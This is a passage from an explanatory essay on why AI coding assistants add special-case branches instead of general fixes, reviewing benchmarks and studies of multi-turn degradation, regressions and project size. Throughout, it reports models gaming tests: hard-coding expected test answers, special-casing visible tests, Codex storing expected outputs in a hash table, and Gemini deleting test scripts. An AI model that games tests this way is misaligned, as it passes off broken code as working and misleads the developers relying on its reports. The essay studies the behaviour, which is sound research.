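A heuristic solution, in this classification, has some structure but doesn't solve the general problem. It might solve small inputs by brute force and return 0 for every large one, because 0 is usually right. Gabor and colleagues don't count this as reward hacking, since it could be the best an agent can do in the time. For a developer with a bug, however, it is special-casing, and by that standard Sonnet 4 special-cased about 23% of the problems and GPT-5 about 1%. All three companies presumably use some form of reinforcement learning on code, so differences this large suggest that how a company does this training matters more than whether it does it, although the harnesses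 also differed, which makes the comparison less clean.

The published percentages imply that Sonnet 4 wrote about 30 heuristic solutions, of which only six passed the visible tests. The 90% in the worked example is therefore too high for contest problems, where a few branches seldom satisfy a whole set of tests. A bug report with one failing input is much easier to satisfy with a branch.

On the nine faulty problems, Codex hard-coded test answers in four, Claude Code in three and Gemini CLI in two. The counts are tiny, but the rates are far higher than on the sound problems, and they are consistent with both the worked example and Anthropic's remark about conflicting tests. In one of the faulty problems, the tests required a different number of decimal places for each answer, following no rule. Claude's program calculated the result correctly, then compared it with eight known values, such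 as 33.4 and 929.0, to print each in the required form. Gabor and colleagues accept this as legitimate because the program does the calculation. The program looks much like the price parser after three rounds, and the tests are at fault.

*EvilGenie* also compares models from different periods in the same harness, the newest being Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a notably high rate of reward hacking on the sound problems, which independently supports Anthropic's account. Anthropic's later reasoning models hacked less, but there was no significant trend over time across all developers. Gabor and colleagues caution that the hacking may only have moved to harder problems, since the newer models solve more of the ones tested.

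*ImpossibleBench*, which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini published in October 2025, removes that uncertainty by making it impossible to pass honestly. They altered the tests of existing coding problems to contradict the specification or one another, and told agents not to modify the tests. An agent that passes must have broken the intended rules. According to Gabor and colleagues' summary of the results, GPT-5 passed on contest problems around 0% of the time and Sonnet 4 around 5%. Those rates are for one harness and exclude the other half of the benchmark, which uses bugs from real projects.

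The contrast with EvilGenie's faulty problems, where the same two models hard-coded in 44% and 33% of cases, is hard to reconcile with a habit of passing tests by any means. Gabor and colleagues suggest that a model hard-codes more readily when the answer is correct, even if the model would have chosen a different one, than when the answer is wrong. If so, the learned habit has limits, and a model's response depends on the problem's requirements as well as on what passes the tests. This explanation is only a plausible guess, since one side of the comparison has just nine problems. A rate of zero isn't obviously ideal, because developers would often want a faulty test corrected, provided the agent mentions it.

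### Overfitting without a trained habit

Software that repairs programs automatically was special-casing long before language models could write code. GenProg made random changes to a faulty program and kept the versions that did best on the tests. Weimer, one of its creators, gave it a sorting program to repair, and the tests checked only whether the output was in order. Gabor and colleagues recount that GenProg produced a program that returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list is never out of order. In 2015, Smith and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both showed that repair tools overfitted to their tests.

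GenProg could not carry habits from one program to the next. It searched until a patch passed the tests, then returned that patch. An assistant that was never rewarded for special-casing can produce special cases in the same way. In the worked example, special cases made up 27% of the passing solutions before any training, because the failed attempts were discarded. An agent makes the same selection when it stops at the first passing patch, and so does a user who accepts a fix once the reported input works. A single special-cased patch is therefore weak evidence that training went wrong.

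Selection can't be the whole explanation, however, because it operates only when something checks the attempts. In the experiments by Cai and colleagues, Claude wrote its special case for an empty time series in a first answer, when it couldn't run tests. It already had some tendency to write such code, although that tendency need not have come from reinforcement learning. Models also learn from large amounts of code written by people, who often add special cases themselves.

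Selection also fails to explain why models differ so much on identical tasks. If weak tests were enough to explain special-casing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet shouldn't stand out among models that face the same tests in the same harness, and the sandbox rates shouldn't fall so steeply between closely related models. Those differences must come from the models, and training is the obvious candidate. But when a change in training reduces a behaviour, it shows that training can control the behaviour without showing that earlier training created it. The best evidence that training creates special-casing is still what Anthropic saw in its training transcripts.

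The two explanations also work together. Reinforcement learning needs some successful special cases to reward, and selection by the tests supplies them.

### Conversations that contain no tests

Many programmers see assistants add special cases in a chat window, where there is no test suite to pass or score to earn, so a theory about passing tests at first seems to explain little of this behavior.

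Defenders of this view can reply that a trained habit can appear without the original reward. A bug report resembles a failing test because it contains an input and the expected output, and it will be considered settled once that input works. A model that has learned to make a particular failure go away might treat "it crashes on 1,299.00" the same way.

There is some evidence that habits carry over from training, but only to other situations with something to pass. Anthropic first detected special-casing by Claude 3.7 Sonnet during training, and the model also did it in evaluations that resembled ordinary agent work. EvilGenie used folders assembled for the benchmark, and agents still hard-coded answers there. Gemini's deletions are a smaller example. In those runs, it deleted the test script after its solution had passed, which gained it nothing. Gabor and colleagues think this probably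 comes from training the model to tidy up its own test files.

None of this evidence comes from chats. Anthropic reports that special-casing occurs mainly in agent sessions after several failures and that user testing missed it, which counts against a broad effect. A direct test would give the same bug reports, without any tests, to one model before and after reinforcement learning on test scores, then count the special-case branches each version writes. The benchmarks and system cards above don't include that comparison, so it is a reasonable but untested guess that the habit carries over into chats.

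A habit of giving up on general solutions can explain the third branch in the price parser example better than the first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet began with general solutions and turned to special cases when they failed, but the assistant in the example added a branch in its first reply, before anything it wrote had failed. An assistant that had not identified the missing number format would write that first branch as an honest attempt to fix the bug, whatever its training had rewarded.

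## The view that earlier failed attempts in the conversation mislead the model

When the user in the price parser example reports "1,299", the context already contains the assistant's first branch and its message that the bug is fixed. On this view, they harm the next attempt by giving the model a wrong answer of its own to build on. Given the same report in an empty conversation, it might have asked about number formats. The view tries to explain why the second and third attempts are no better, but it doesn't explain why the assistant added the first branch.

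### Four mechanisms

In the simplest version of this view, the model continues from its own wrong diagnosis. A language model produces text that fits the text before it. If the earlier text attributes the crash to unusual strings, a branch that handles one more unusual string fits well.

Another version of this view attributes the problem to accumulating requirements. Each request adds a behavior the code must preserve, and new code can break that behavior even if all the earlier answers were right. For example, the branch for "1,299" broke the handling of the petrol price.

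The length of the conversation may also matter. If a user mentions in the first message that one supplier is German and then pastes in thousands of lines of logs, the fact is still in the context, but the model may make less use of it. Once the session grows too long, compaction may keep a decision but drop the reason for it. The summary might record that `parse_price` strips commas from some strings, but not that this was a stopgap.

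All four can make a long session go badly, so they are easy to confuse, but they predict different things:

| Mechanism | When failures should appear | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis in the context | After a wrong attempt, with new attempts that resemble it | Removing the failed attempts, even if text of equal length replaces them |
| New code clashes with old requirements | As soon as a request affects existing behaviour, even after correct answers | Rerunning the earlier tests |
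| Long context | Gradually, whether or not the earlier text is correct | Repeating the relevant facts at the end |
| Compaction | Suddenly, after a summary replaces the early conversation | Keeping the reasons for decisions in the summary |

### The rehash loop

In an essay for the publisher O'Reilly, Stellman describes a "rehash loop". The assistant's code is almost right, so the developer adjusts the prompt, and the assistant returns the same wrong solution with renamed variables or reordered statements. He thinks the model has used up the helpful information in the conversation and is rearranging what is left. The developer then has to find and supply what is missing, perhaps a constraint, an example or an unstated goal.

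This fits the price parser well, since the missing piece there is the number format. But Stellman blames missing information, whereas the usual complaint is that the failed attempts themselves mislead the model. He suggests asking the assistant what it is assuming, or describing the loop to a different model in a new chat. A new chat gets a new description of the problem, but it also leaves out the failed code, so if it works, either change could be the reason. Stellman offers no measurements, and his figure for the size of a context, a few thousand tokens (word fragments), is long out of date.

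### Requirements that arrive one at a time

The best-known measurements come from Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces, covering six kinds of task, including writing Python functions. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. As a control, the model received all the pieces at once in a bulleted list, which kept the wording much the same but removed the conversation.

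Fifteen models scored 39% lower on average when the pieces came one at a time, while the bulleted list cost them only about 5%. These are the scores for code from five of the stronger models:

| Model | Full instruction | Bulleted list | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0 | 76.2 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 86.4 | 87.2 | 53.0 |
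| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4 | 97.1 | 70.9 |

The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, but their performance dropped too. Laban and colleagues suggest that reasoning may even hurt, because reasoning models gave longer replies, and longer replies contained more assumptions. Across all models and tasks, the best runs got only 16% worse, but the gap between the best and worst runs of the same instruction more than doubled. A developer who gets a very poor answer in such a conversation may therefore have been unlucky.

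Laban and colleagues argue that models propose a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on that solution when the missing facts arrive. In a follow-up experiment that supports this, the user repeated every requirement in a single message at the end of the conversation. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, but a bulleted list of the requirements with no conversation before it scored 90.9. In both cases the latest message the model received contained all the facts, so the remaining 14-point gap presumably comes from the earlier conversation, either its wrong answers or its length. Length is the less likely cause, because in another experiment models got lost in conversations of only two turns.

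In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain the same drop differently. They argue that the models keep their ability but misjudge what the user wants. The two explanations are hard to distinguish in a bug fix. For example, an assistant that assumes American prices has misjudged what the user wants, and its assumption then stays in the context as working code.

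### Whether errors lead to more errors

Laban and colleagues let each conversation run without intervening, so they couldn't isolate the harm done by the wrong answers. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave the model a list of words, each with a number. In every turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

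At the same number of turns, the model was less accurate when the history contained more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, so length alone barely affected their accuracy, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict text, because the most likely continuation of a run of wrong answers is another wrong answer.

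They also looked for the same pattern in failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimate that it accounts for roughly 20% to 48% of failures, depending on the benchmark. None of the three benchmarks is about fixing code, and Sinha and colleagues caution that judging whether a step was correct is subjective in such tasks.

With reasoning switched on, however, Qwen3 models were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning never referred back to those answers. If that held in general, self-conditioning would mostly be a problem of the past, because current coding assistants usually reason before they act.

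This immunity to earlier errors doesn't hold in general. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem with one or two wrong solutions, told them to check each solution first, and asked for a new one. Scores typically fell by 10 to 20 points. On a test of reasoning about code, all eight open models lost between 6 and 27 points after seeing a single wrong solution. Those eight included Qwen3 models, so the same family can be immune to its old errors in one setting and do worse because of them in another.

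The difference probably comes from the task. A model that keeps a running total can ignore its earlier answers and add up the numbers again, but a wrong solution to the same problem is harder to ignore, particularly when the model is told to examine it. Debugging is closer to the second case because the assistant has to work on code that already contains its last attempt.

Most scores still fell substantially when Cheng and colleagues labelled the earlier solution as incorrect and warned the models against copying it. To see how the wrong solution affected new ones, they used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Each answer can be drawn as a tree, so the researchers could count the changes needed to turn one answer into another. New answers were closer in structure to the wrong one than answers written without it, even when the models had been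 told it was wrong. This is the best evidence for the rehash loop, and it suggests that "that's still wrong" is a weak correction by itself.

The effect was small for the strongest models, which Cheng and colleagues tested only on competition mathematics, with 10 to 21 problems per contest. After one wrong solution, GPT-5 lost about six points on two of the four contests and stayed within about a point of its normal score on the other two, while Gemini 3 Pro never lost more than four. Nemotron models recovered when they correctly judged the earlier solution to be wrong, and occasionally did better than without it, but GPT-OSS-20B stayed far below its normal score even when it made the same judgment. It also became less accurate each time it revised its own answers. A later section considers whether a developer should start fresh, which is a separate question because hard bugs themselves lead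 to more failed attempts.

### Newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one behind RepoLaunch) repeated Laban and colleagues' comparison with five models in September 2026, in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. Revealing the requirements one at a time still lowered scores by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5, less than the 19.3 points for the much older GPT-4o.

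They then tested whether the models' own replies were responsible. They replayed each conversation with the same user messages, but replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged." If the replies do harm, scores should rise. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) states this prediction as an inequality:

p(correct | U, A) < p(correct | U)

U stands for the user's messages and A for the assistant's earlier replies. In words, the model is less likely on average to answer correctly when its earlier replies are in the context. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which leaving out these replies recovered much of the lost accuracy.

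In the replays, the inequality held overall, but only by 2.7 points. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tasks that involve calling other software and fell by 13.3 points on code. The earlier replies probably contained code that the model needed, although a series of replies saying only "Acknowledged." might also have prompted it to answer too briefly. Either way, the result counts against the view that a coding session goes wrong mainly because of the assistant's own words.

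In 264 replayed conversations, the researchers compared the short replacement with one repeated until it was as long as the original reply. Scores rose by 6.9 points with the short version and 6.8 with the long one, so almost all of the benefit came from removing the original content rather than from shortening the text. When they replaced one reply at a time in conversations that had gone badly, 31.5% of the replacements helped, 10.8% hurt and the rest made no difference. How close the reply was to the end hardly mattered, so developers can't rely on position to find the harmful part of a conversation and delete it.

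Other recent results are mixed. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) used a model to review 150 real conversations and found that earlier replies did harm in roughly 14% of turns. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests, about 65% on the first follow-up and 68.6% on the second. If errors kept causing more errors, the second follow-up should have scored lower than the first. However, the benchmark's automatic judge didn't see the earlier tool results, which may have distorted the scores. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering. Most still lost accuracy over a conversation, but at least one kept nearly all of it, so the loss isn't inevitable.

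There is much less evidence about compaction, and none of it comes from coding. *MIRAGE* (2026) asked assistants questions about earlier material at several points in a session. GPT-5 answered 76 of 100 questions correctly throughout, including after compaction. A small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, got 26 questions wrong deep into the session and right again after compaction, presumably because the summary brought buried facts back into view. So compaction can help, but these were questions about facts, and a session could keep every fact about a program and still lose the reason for a design decision. (A later section covers a related fault, a bug that erased Claude's earlier reasoning.)

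### New requests that break old behaviour

All of this evidence concerns wrong or premature answers. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, studied what happens to code that works. In July 2026 they reported on 542 small Python tasks, each turned into a conversation of eight turns. The model first writes a function. The next seven requests ask it to:

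- validate the input
- accept numbers typed as text
- cache results, meaning store them for reuse
- add a feature
- turn the function into a class
- add logging or usage statistics
- speed up the algorithm.

Each request tells the model to preserve what earlier turns established. After every turn, the researchers reran the tests for the original function, changing only how they called the code once it had become a class. Six models went through every conversation, which gave 26,016 versions of the code to test. The table shows the average percentage of the original tests that passed:

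| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 7 | Turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.2 | 79.9 | 75.9 | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.6 | 81.3 | 80.4 | 78.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 84.5 | 75.4 | 63.5 | 58.8 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.7 | 62.8 | 49.5 | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| DS-R1-Distill-32B | 77.5 | 71.3 | 24.7 | 49.9 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1 | 63.0 | 49.5 | 47.7 | 31.6 |

In 40% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model, the code lost behaviour that had worked. Even among tasks where a model passed every test at turn 1, 46% to 82% had at least one failing test by turn 8.

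If a long context caused the losses, they should build up gradually and come mostly at the end. Only Llama, which fell by 16 points at the last turn, comes close to this pattern. Five of the six models had their largest loss at turn 2 or turn 3, when the conversation was still short. GPT-4o then lost only about one point between turns 3 and 7, while its code grew from 28 lines to 79. Two models recovered part of their loss.

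Four annotators labelled 384 failures by cause, and they agreed well (Fleiss' kappa 0.80). In 55.7% of the failures, the new code conflicted with an earlier requirement. In 21.1%, the model had lost or only partly retained information from an earlier turn, and in 10.7% the code had grown too complex or lost a necessary part. The rest were errors from turn 1. Without those, conflicts make up 64% of the failures and lost information 24%.

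More than half of the conflicts were what Ma and colleagues call over-guarding, where new validation rejects input that the specification allows. Suppose a function should return 0 for an empty list. A user asks the model to validate the function's input, and the model adds a check that treats an empty list as an error. The model may be able to state the original rule and still add the check without detecting that it breaks the rule. Most of the other conflicts were semantic collisions, in which new logic contradicts old logic and gives wrong results. The comma-stripping branch in the price parser similarly gave a wrong result for "1.299,00".

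### Reminders and rollbacks

If forgetting were the main problem, a reminder should solve most of it. Ma and colleagues tested this on two models by listing the requirements from earlier turns before each new request. They compared it with a Verification Gate, which reruns the original tests after each turn. If the pass rate has dropped and an earlier version passed, the gate resends the current request with that version and the number of failed tests. The model gets one retry, and the gate keeps the result if it passes at least as many tests as the rejected version.

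| Model | Remedy | Tests passed, turn 1 | Tests passed, turn 8 | Tasks with a regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | None | 87.6% | 75.8% | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Reminder | 91.2% | 80.1% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Gate | 91.1% | 87.9% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Both | 90.5% | 87.0% | 13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 76.1% | 31.6% | 72.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reminder | 76.1% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
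| Llama-3.1-8B | Gate | 76.1% | 47.3% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 76.1% | 42.3% | 59.4% |

The gate raised DeepSeek's final score from 75.8% to 87.9%. About 3.5 of those 12 points came from a higher starting score, which was due to randomness in DeepSeek's service because neither remedy applies before turn 2. Nearly all of the reminders' gain also came from a higher starting score. Over the conversation, DeepSeek lost 11.8 points without help, 11.1 with reminders and 3.2 with the gate. Reminders helped Llama by about four points, but both models scored slightly lower with the two remedies combined than with the gate alone.

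This is weaker evidence against simple forgetting than it first appears. In Ma and colleagues' example, the reminder at turn 4 lists the requests from turns 2 and 3 but not the original task, which is what the tests check. A reminder that included it might have helped more. The early losses and the annotators' labels are stronger evidence against forgetting because they don't depend on the reminder's wording.

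The gate's advantage is also somewhat overstated, because the gate uses the same tests that produce the final score, and a second try will sometimes pass by chance. Before the function becomes a class at turn 6, those tests don't check whether the model carried out the newest request. A retry that left out the validation altogether could pass them, and the gate would keep it. A developer who adopts this method should therefore write a test for the new request as well as rerun the old ones.

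The conversations in Ma and colleagues' study also differ greatly from most real debugging. In 322 of the 542 tasks, the reference solution is one to three lines long. The requests follow fixed templates, newer models have overtaken all six tested, and the models couldn't run the code themselves. Most importantly, the user keeps asking for something new and never reports that the last fix failed. The study therefore shows how a second request can break the result of the first, but not how a model responds after a failed fix.

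In the price parser example, a gate would have caught the branch for "1,299" immediately if the tests had included the petrol price, and it would have sent the assistant back to the previous version. But without knowing the number format, the assistant would have to break either the petrol price or the laptop price on its next attempt. The gate would keep one of the two versions, and the failing test would at least show the developer that the two requirements conflict.

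## The view that large or tangled projects hide the cause

The price parser is short and easy to read. In a real shop, it would be in one file, and the code that identifies which supplier sent a price list would be in another. The error message would name only the parser's file. An assistant that reads only that file finds a string and a failing line but nothing that specifies the number format, so it patches the line. On this view, special cases pile up because the assistant fixes the symptom without finding the cause.

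The patches can then make the cause harder to find. The branch from round one replaced the crash on "1.299,00" with a wrong price and no error, so the next symptom might be a wrong total on an invoice, several files away from the parser. An assistant that starts from the invoice has to search through more code than one that starts from the crash, and it has more branches to read once it reaches the parser.

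### Three meanings of size

Developers who call a project too big for the assistant may mean that it has many lines of code, that the symptom appears far from the cause, or that the code is disorderly. These often occur together, but not always. A million-line project can have a bug whose error message gives the faulty line number, and a 300-line program can be a single function that is hard to follow.

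*From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) collects 200 regressions from real Java and Python projects. One of them, in a library for running commands on other machines, shows how far a bug's cause can be from its symptom. A developer changed one method so that it doubled every percent sign, which stops Windows from reading the text as a variable. A second, unchanged method still required its callers to handle percent signs themselves, so they escaped the text again. The right fix was to delete the outdated check in the second method. An assistant that only saw the garbled output could easily have added code to strip the extra characters.

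Ho and colleagues call a regression like this remote, because the failure lies in code that the change didn't touch. In a local regression, the change breaks the code it modifies. The researchers tried a range of repair tools, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, on the Java bugs without showing them the change that caused each bug. Together, the tools repaired 25 of 112 local bugs (22%) and 3 of 32 remote ones (9%). We would expect this difference if distance makes bugs harder to fix, but three repairs are too few to rule out chance, and current models are far more capable than the ones tested.

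### Bigger programs, bigger gaps

The most quoted figure on project size comes from *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026), a benchmark that gave agents specifications for 30 programs to build. The smallest was a parser for JSON, a common data format, with about 1,500 lines in the reference version. The largest was an operating system kernel with about 110,000.

The visible tests check each feature separately, and the held-out tests combine features that the specification says must work together. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, while a held-out test groups the rows of a joined table. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

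gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

According to the abstract, the gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, meaning the length of the reference program, not the agent's. In the body of the paper, the figure is about 27 points and describes the 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed. Zhao and colleagues report that the average gap also grows, but they don't give its slope. Code size leaves most of the variation unexplained (R² = 0.21).

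This benchmark can't separate the effect of project size from the effect of the amount of work. The agent starts from empty stubs and writes the whole program, so a larger program always means more work, whereas a bug fix in a large existing project might take three lines. To isolate size, someone would have to plant the same small bug in projects of different sizes and compare the fixes, which none of the studies in this section did.

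Larger tasks in SpecBench also differ in testing and programming language. The smallest and largest tasks both average around 50 visible tests, but the largest reference programs are about nine times as long, so each test has to cover about nine times as much code. Seven of the nine smallest tasks are in Python, and none of the largest are. Part of the growth in the gap could come from thinner testing or a harder language.

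One very large program supports the explanation from testing. Claude's C Compiler has 186,000 lines, more than any of the reference programs, and Opus 4.6 wrote it under continuous human supervision. Its developers tested it against a public collection of more than 900 C programs. On SpecBench's compiler task its gap was 14.5 points, compared with a median of 55 for agents working alone. In nearly all its failures, it accepted an invalid program, and the public collection tests only valid ones. So despite its length, the compiler failed mostly where tests were missing. The comparison somewhat overstates its performance, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from the same public collection.

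Zhao and colleagues label every positive gap "reward hacking", but when they inspected the programs by hand, they found few deliberate exploits. The most common fault was what they call "feature isolation". In the database task, agents wrote separate code for joins and grouping, with no shared record of which columns existed. Each piece worked alone, but when a query used both, the grouping code couldn't find the columns that the join had produced. The price parser has the same structure after three rounds, because each branch correctly handles its own bug report but no shared code defines the number format.

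The exploits were rare but could be extreme. In the compiler task, the agent Codex hashed the source code of each visible test and stored the expected output in a 2,900-line table. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program around the agent kept the table because it compared only visible scores. This is the same selection effect seen in GenProg's time, on a much larger scale.

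Showing the agent some tests that combine features had mixed results. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the improvement is about three tests. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that better tests help an agent that could write the general solution but had no reason to, and can backfire when combining the features is difficult.

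### Code that grows by branches

SpecBench agents build a program to a fixed specification. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on specifications that keep changing, using 36 problems with 196 stages in all. In one problem, the agent writes a search tool for Python files, then extends it to two more languages, then adds searches by code structure, and so on. At each stage the agent receives the new specification and the code it has written so far.

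The assistant is never shown the tests, and only the code carries over from one stage to the next, not the conversation. That makes this benchmark a useful complement to the studies of long conversations. If the work gets worse from stage to stage, failed attempts left in the context can't be the reason.

Orlanski and colleagues measure disorder in two ways. The simpler measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. The other, structural erosion, captures how much of a program's logic has collected in a few overloaded functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which is one plus the number of decisions in it. Each function gets a "mass":

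mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions whose complexity exceeds 10.

For example, the original price parser has two lines and a complexity of 1, so its mass is 1.4. After three rounds it has eight lines, with three `if` statements and one `and`, which raises its complexity to 5 and its mass to 14.1, ten times as much. It still adds nothing to erosion, because 5 is below the threshold. With six more `if` branches it would exceed the threshold, and its whole mass would count toward erosion.

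Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, the main function that Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. It included a hand-written loop in which seven options each had the same pair of branches, and the model never moved the shared logic into a function of its own. Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 Python projects maintained by people, treating sampled changes in each project's history as the equivalent of stages:

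| Measure | Projects maintained by people | Agents' programs |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Verbosity | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0053 | 0.0264 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0022 | 0.0144 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 53% | 77% |

The growth rates aren't quite comparable. Each stage adds a whole feature, while a change to a real project may only correct a message, so I would expect the agents to add more per step even if their code were equally tidy. The levels are more informative, although new programs built around a single command may naturally put more logic into fewer functions.

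The human projects also suggest that disorder needn't increase with size. They range from hobby projects to frameworks with two million lines of code. Average erosion was 0.33 in projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars and 0.37 in those with at least 10,000. Stars measure popularity, which is only a rough guide to size, but a strong link between size and disorder would probably have produced a larger difference.

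No agent passed every stage of any problem. GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, passed all the tests at 14.8% of stages. This measure is strict because each stage includes the tests from all earlier ones, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of stages when those earlier tests were excluded, and 66.8% when only the core tests counted. Across models, the success rate on the core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5% over the course of a problem.

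That decline may come from harder tasks in the later stages rather than from disorder in the code. A good control would give some agents a tidy version of the program at a late stage and compare their results with those of agents that continue from their own code. Orlanski and colleagues deliberately avoided replacing the code, because they wanted agents to keep working with the results of their early decisions.

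They did run an experiment that comes close. A prompt listed habits of wasteful and overcomplicated code and told the agent to avoid them. The table shows the results without the prompt and then with it:

| Model | Erosion | Stages with all tests passed | Stages with core tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 11.2% → 11.2% | 60.7% → 57.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 10.7% → 9.2% | 62.8% → 61.2% |
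| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% | 66.8% → 63.3% |

Cutting disorder by a third to a half or more raised none of the scores, as it should have if disorder were the main reason agents fail at later stages. The prompt may also have done harm that hid a benefit, for instance by discouraging checks that the held-out tests required, and a few stages may be too short a time for tidy code to help. But this is the only experiment here that changed the disorder itself, and its results don't support the idea that tangled code is what makes the assistant fail. SlopCodeBench does establish that agents pile up branches even with an empty context and no tests to satisfy.

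### Finding the place and still getting it wrong

For a bug fix, the more direct question is whether the assistant finds the right place to make it. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) studied PatchAgent, an agent that repairs security bugs in C and C++ programs. They ran it ten times on each bug and identified the 24 bugs it never fixed.

In nine of the 24, PatchAgent never found or examined the place where the developers made their repair. In another nine, it looked at the correct line but then drifted away and edited something else. In the remaining six, it stayed on the correct line, but its patches didn't compile or didn't stop the crash. So in 15 of the 24 cases, the agent looked at the right line and still failed. Wang and colleagues attribute the drifting to clutter, because long chains of function calls, unrelated files and stray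 snippets had built up in the context alongside the relevant code. This is plausible, but they inferred it from reading the runs and didn't test it by removing the clutter.

These are the hardest bugs for one tool, so the proportions don't apply to ordinary bug fixes. The definition of the correct place is also debatable, because Wang and colleagues take it from the developers' patches but argue elsewhere in the paper that developers often patch symptoms too.

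In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) ran four models in one harness on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects. They used GPT-5.5 to identify the earliest stage that had gone wrong in each failed run: finding the file, finding the lines, writing the patch, or checking it. Human annotators independently labelled 50 of the failures, and each agreed with GPT-5.5 on at least 87.5% of the ones they labelled.

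With Nemotron-3 30B, the smallest model, 56.3% of failures began with the wrong file. With the 550B version of the same model the figure was 16.4%, and 64.9% of failures were bad patches in the right place. Those are shares of failures, and the larger model failed much less often. Multiplying by the number of failed runs gives the outcome for all 500 issues:

| Outcome | Nemotron-3 30B | Nemotron-3 120B | Nemotron-3 550B | Mistral Medium 3.5 |
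|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 25% | 44% | 66% | 69% |
| Didn't find the file | 42% | 25% | 6% | 5% |
| Found the file but not the lines | 7% | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| Found the lines but wrote a wrong patch | 24% | 25% | 22% | 19% |
| Failed at checking | 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% |

Failures to find the file almost disappear as the models improve, while wrong patches in the right place remain at around a fifth to a quarter of all issues. That share holds steady because more of the larger models' runs reach the right lines, even though fewer of those runs end in a wrong patch (about 25% for the 550B model, compared with about 47% for the 30B model). When a strong model gets a fix wrong, the problem is usually the patch rather than the search. Wrong patches include fixes that are "incorrect, incomplete, or overly narrow", so special cases fall under this label, though Fan and colleagues don't count them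 separately.

Even failures to find the file depend less on the project than they seem to. On the same projects and bugs, Mistral failed at this stage in 5% of issues when it had a full set of tools for reading, searching and editing files, and in about 23% when it could only type shell commands. With only shell commands, it never edited anything in a third of all runs. The smallest model often stopped early, and its median run lasted five steps when it had no planning tool to keep a task list in front of it.

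A large project can also do harm by filling the context with files and search results. Fan and colleagues tested agents with a context of 32,000 tokens and no way of shortening the history. On average, 78.7% of runs ran out of room, most while the agent was still searching. With 128,000 tokens the share fell to 8.7%, and with any method of trimming or summarising the history it was zero at every context size. Running out of room was probably a serious limit for older assistants, but it is a much smaller one for an agent that has a large context and can shorten its history effectively.

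The results of Cai and colleagues support the same conclusion, because the models they tested often changed the wrong code even with no project to search. Ho and colleagues describe one case in which a program printed timestamps incorrectly because an expression contained the number 30 where it needed 29. GPT-4o used the failure message to find the exact line, but it replaced the expression with a special case that works only when the fraction of a second has nine digits, as it did in the test.

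Fan and colleagues don't break their results down by project size, and their issues all come from established Python projects, so the search might still fail more often in a private codebase with several million lines. In the research so far, distance and clutter explain some failures, particularly with weaker models, but not why an assistant that is looking at the right line writes a branch for one input.

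### Evidence to gather before the edit

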